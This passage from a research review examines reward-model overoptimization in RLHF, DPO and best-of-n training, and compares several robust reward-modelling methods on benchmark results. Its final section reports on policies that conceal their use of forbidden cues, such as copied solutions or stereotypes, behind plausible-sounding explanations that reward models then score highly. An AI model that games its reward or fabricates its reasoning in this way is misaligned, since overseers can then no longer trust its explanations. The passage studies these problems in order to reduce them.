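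If explanations reduce reliance on spurious features, they should lower β and make the peak come later. But α and β also depend on how many comparisons the reward model trained on, so a later peak would fit the speed-up view too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies this dependence and how far a developer can safely optimize given M comparisons. To tell the two views apart, researchers would again need label-only models trained on several times as many comparisons, but this time they would compare whole curves.

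The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse, as one would expect if policies shift to other shortcuts. A survey from April 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still describes overoptimization as a problem for RLHF, DPO and best-of-n selection.

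### How hard the policies pushed

Developers of four of the reward models from the last two sections also optimized against them.

| Reward model | Optimization | When they measured quality |
|---|---|---|
| CROME | Best of 4, 8, 16 and 32 | At each n |
| RRM | Best of 8 and 64, and DPO for up to two epochs | At both values of n, and after DPO |
| R-Align | Reinforcement learning, number of steps not stated | During training for two other judges, at the end for R-Align |
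| *EnGRICH* | 100 steps of reinforcement learning | At the end |

Best-of-n is a mild form of optimization. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.5 for n = 32 and 3.2 for n = 64.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* tested CROME on answers from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to 2,985 RewardBench prompts. CROME and an ordinary reward model each picked an answer, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 4 candidates per prompt, CROME won 28% of the comparisons and lost 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Its lead grew from 14 points to 23, but ties fell from 58% to 33%, and in both cases CROME won about 67% of the comparisons that had a winner. Against RRM, its share was also about two thirds throughout. CROME's developers expect its advantage to matter most when there are many candidates, because rare spurious features turn up among them.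 If policies had been increasingly exploiting the other reward models, CROME's share of the decided comparisons should have risen, but it hardly did.

Two other tests used more specific measures of quality. On GSM8K, which consists of school math problems with known answers, the responses CROME picked were more accurate than the others' at every n. On WildGuardTest, a safety test, the responses it picked complied with harmful requests less often, and this gap widened as n grew, while refusal rates on harmless requests were similar. The widening gap is the better sign of robustness under search, although what Gemini had learned about harm may account for part of it.

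Liu and colleagues found that harder search had a clearer effect with RRM, the method that shuffles answers between questions. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, statistically adjusted for length. Lengths are in characters.

| Optimization | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, RRM | Length, ordinary | Length, RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 3,072 | 1,770 |
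| Best of 64 | 40.5 | 62.8 | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5 | 52.5 | 2,416 | 1,723 |

Going from 8 candidates to 64 raised the win rate by 15 points with RRM and by less than 4 with the ordinary reward model. The ordinary model apparently based much of its selection among the extra candidates on something other than quality. Neither win rate had started to fall, so the experiment covers only the range where more candidates still help.

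Much of the advantage of RRM, which uses no explanations, seems to come from relying less on length. Liu and colleagues also trained a DPO policy with ODIN, an earlier method that splits the reward into quality and length parts and discards the length part. That policy scored 48.3, about three quarters of the way from the ordinary policy's score to that of RRM's policy. It also scored slightly higher than RRM's policy on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations (8.39 against 8.31).

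The DPO experiment is also a weak test of whether a policy would learn to exploit the reward model. The original policy wrote five answers per prompt, the reward model chose the best and worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. The reward model never scored the policy's later answers, so training could not reinforce any new exploit that appeared in them. ReCouPLe's robot policies had the same limitation because they learned from fixed recordings.

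### Reinforcement learning against supervised critiques

Lai and colleagues report the only case here in which quality collapsed while the reward rose. Before training any reward models of their own, they used two existing ones, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. RRM-32B is a "reward reasoning model" unrelated to Liu and colleagues' RRM. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differed in accuracy by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had wrong reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. During training, the reward rose steadily under both. The policy's average score on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

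This shows that accuracy on fixed pairs can reveal little about how well a judge works once a policy is trained against it. It is weaker evidence that bad reasons caused the collapse, because the two judges also differ in size, training and many other respects.

Lai and colleagues then trained policies against their own reward models. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one written in advance by another model. The policy earned +1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost or exceeded the other answer's length by more than a set limit of 40% to 60%. The length rule blocked the most familiar shortcut for every judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about length bias. A reward of ±1 also prevents one absurdly high score from dominating, although a policy can still learn a trick that wins most comparisons.

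| Judge | Average over eight benchmarks, 8B judge | Average over eight benchmarks, 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without extra training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Verdict only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The policy started at 53.9. Supervising the reasons added about 2 points at both judge sizes, whereas training on verdicts alone barely made the judge more useful. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, R-Align's policy beat the verdict-only one by 6.4 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It lost by 3.4 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and scored below its own starting point there. Lai and colleagues report only final scores for these policies, so we can't tell whether R-Align delayed a decline or just produced a better judge from the start.

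They also found that a policy's final quality correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how often its judge was right for the right reason, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's accuracy alone. Most of that difference comes from RRM-32B. Across the six judges in the table, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for being right for the right reason and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy alone. Being right for the right reason is still the better predictor, but how much better can't be established from six judges in one family of models.

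*EnGRICH* used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the policy and versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as judges. At each of 100 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, about 51,000 answers in all. The judge ranked each group of eight through a knockout tournament in which an answer dropped out after two losses. Rewards ran from 1 down to 0 according to rank.

| Judge's training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
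|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 39.6 | 84.8 | 15.2 |
| Verdict only | 40.5 | 83.7 | 19.2 |
| Rationale consistency | 40.2 | 83.6 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 40.4 | 84.1 | 19.7 |
| *EnGRICH* | 42.8 | 87.1 | 21.4 |

The two earlier ways of supervising critiques produced policies about as good as verdict-only training did, so including human reasons in the judge's training was not enough to improve the policy. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer followed its instructions, the policies trained against three of the judges scored slightly lower than before training, while the policy trained against EnGRICH's judge scored higher. The gap between EnGRICH and verdict-only training is about 18 of the test's 541 prompts.

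Tournament rewards make overoptimization hard to see during training. Because rewards depend on rank, each group of eight answers has the same average reward however good or bad the answers are, so there is no rising score to compare with quality. An outside measure taken every ten steps would have been another way to detect overoptimization. Training for 100 steps is also short, since a judge that relies less on spurious features should gain its advantage mainly later, after the policy has had time to find what the weaker judge overrates.

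### When the explanation becomes the target

Policies often write out their reasoning before answering, and a reward model that reads this reasoning can reward it for sounding right. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks where a policy could gain by hiding how it reached its answer. In one, the prompt contained an algebra question and some worked solutions, possibly including the solution to that question, and told the policy not to use them. In the other, the policy chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone's profession and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

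Two openly available Skywork reward models scored the answers. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the reward models gave lower scores to correct answers that disclosed using them, but still gave high scores to correct answers that did not mention using them. The models could not distinguish an honest derivation from a copied result with a derivation written around it.

Best-of-16 selection with the larger judge raised accuracy on the algebra questions from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share of answers that admitted using the forbidden solutions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. This is weak evidence of more concealed copying, because accuracy also rose when the forbidden solution was absent, and the gap between the two conditions shrank slightly, from 17.0 to 15.1 points. The pronoun task gives better evidence. Naming the profession raised the share of stereotyped answers by 7.9 points before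 selection and 23.1 points after it, while admissions increased by less than 10 points.

Ferreira and colleagues then gave the judge evidence about what had caused the policy's answer. They removed the forbidden cue from the prompt, ran the policy again and checked whether its answer changed. If it did, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the policy had used the cue, before the judge scored it. A stricter version added the sentence only if the policy gave the correct or stereotyped answer with the cue but not without it.

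They used these scores to choose the best and worst of ten responses for DPO. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were unfaithful after DPO. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the policy gave the cued answer only when the cue was present and did not mention the cue. Each figure is based on a majority of 16 responses per question.

| Training | Algebra, 8B judge | Algebra, 27B judge | Pronouns, 8B judge | Pronouns, 27B judge |
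|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 27.6 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| DPO, ordinary judge | 35.8 | 39.0 | 12.4 | 26.0 |
| DPO, admission if the answer changed | 33.5 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| DPO, stricter version | 29.9 | 34.3 | 4.4 | 15.2 |

Ordinary DPO made explanations less faithful in three of the four cases, and faithfulness fell more with the larger judge. The added evidence helped in all four. When the policy gave only its single most likely response, the evidence helped in six of eight comparisons, and the two exceptions were both on algebra with the larger judge. On algebra, every trained policy in the table remained less faithful than the untrained one.

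This remedy works only for a cue that developers already suspect and can remove from the prompt. It also supplies information that supervised critiques lack, since the judges trained with R-Align and EnGRICH still receive only the text of an answer. A judge that has learned to reward sound reasoning for the right reasons may still reward a fabricated derivation because the derivation is sound.
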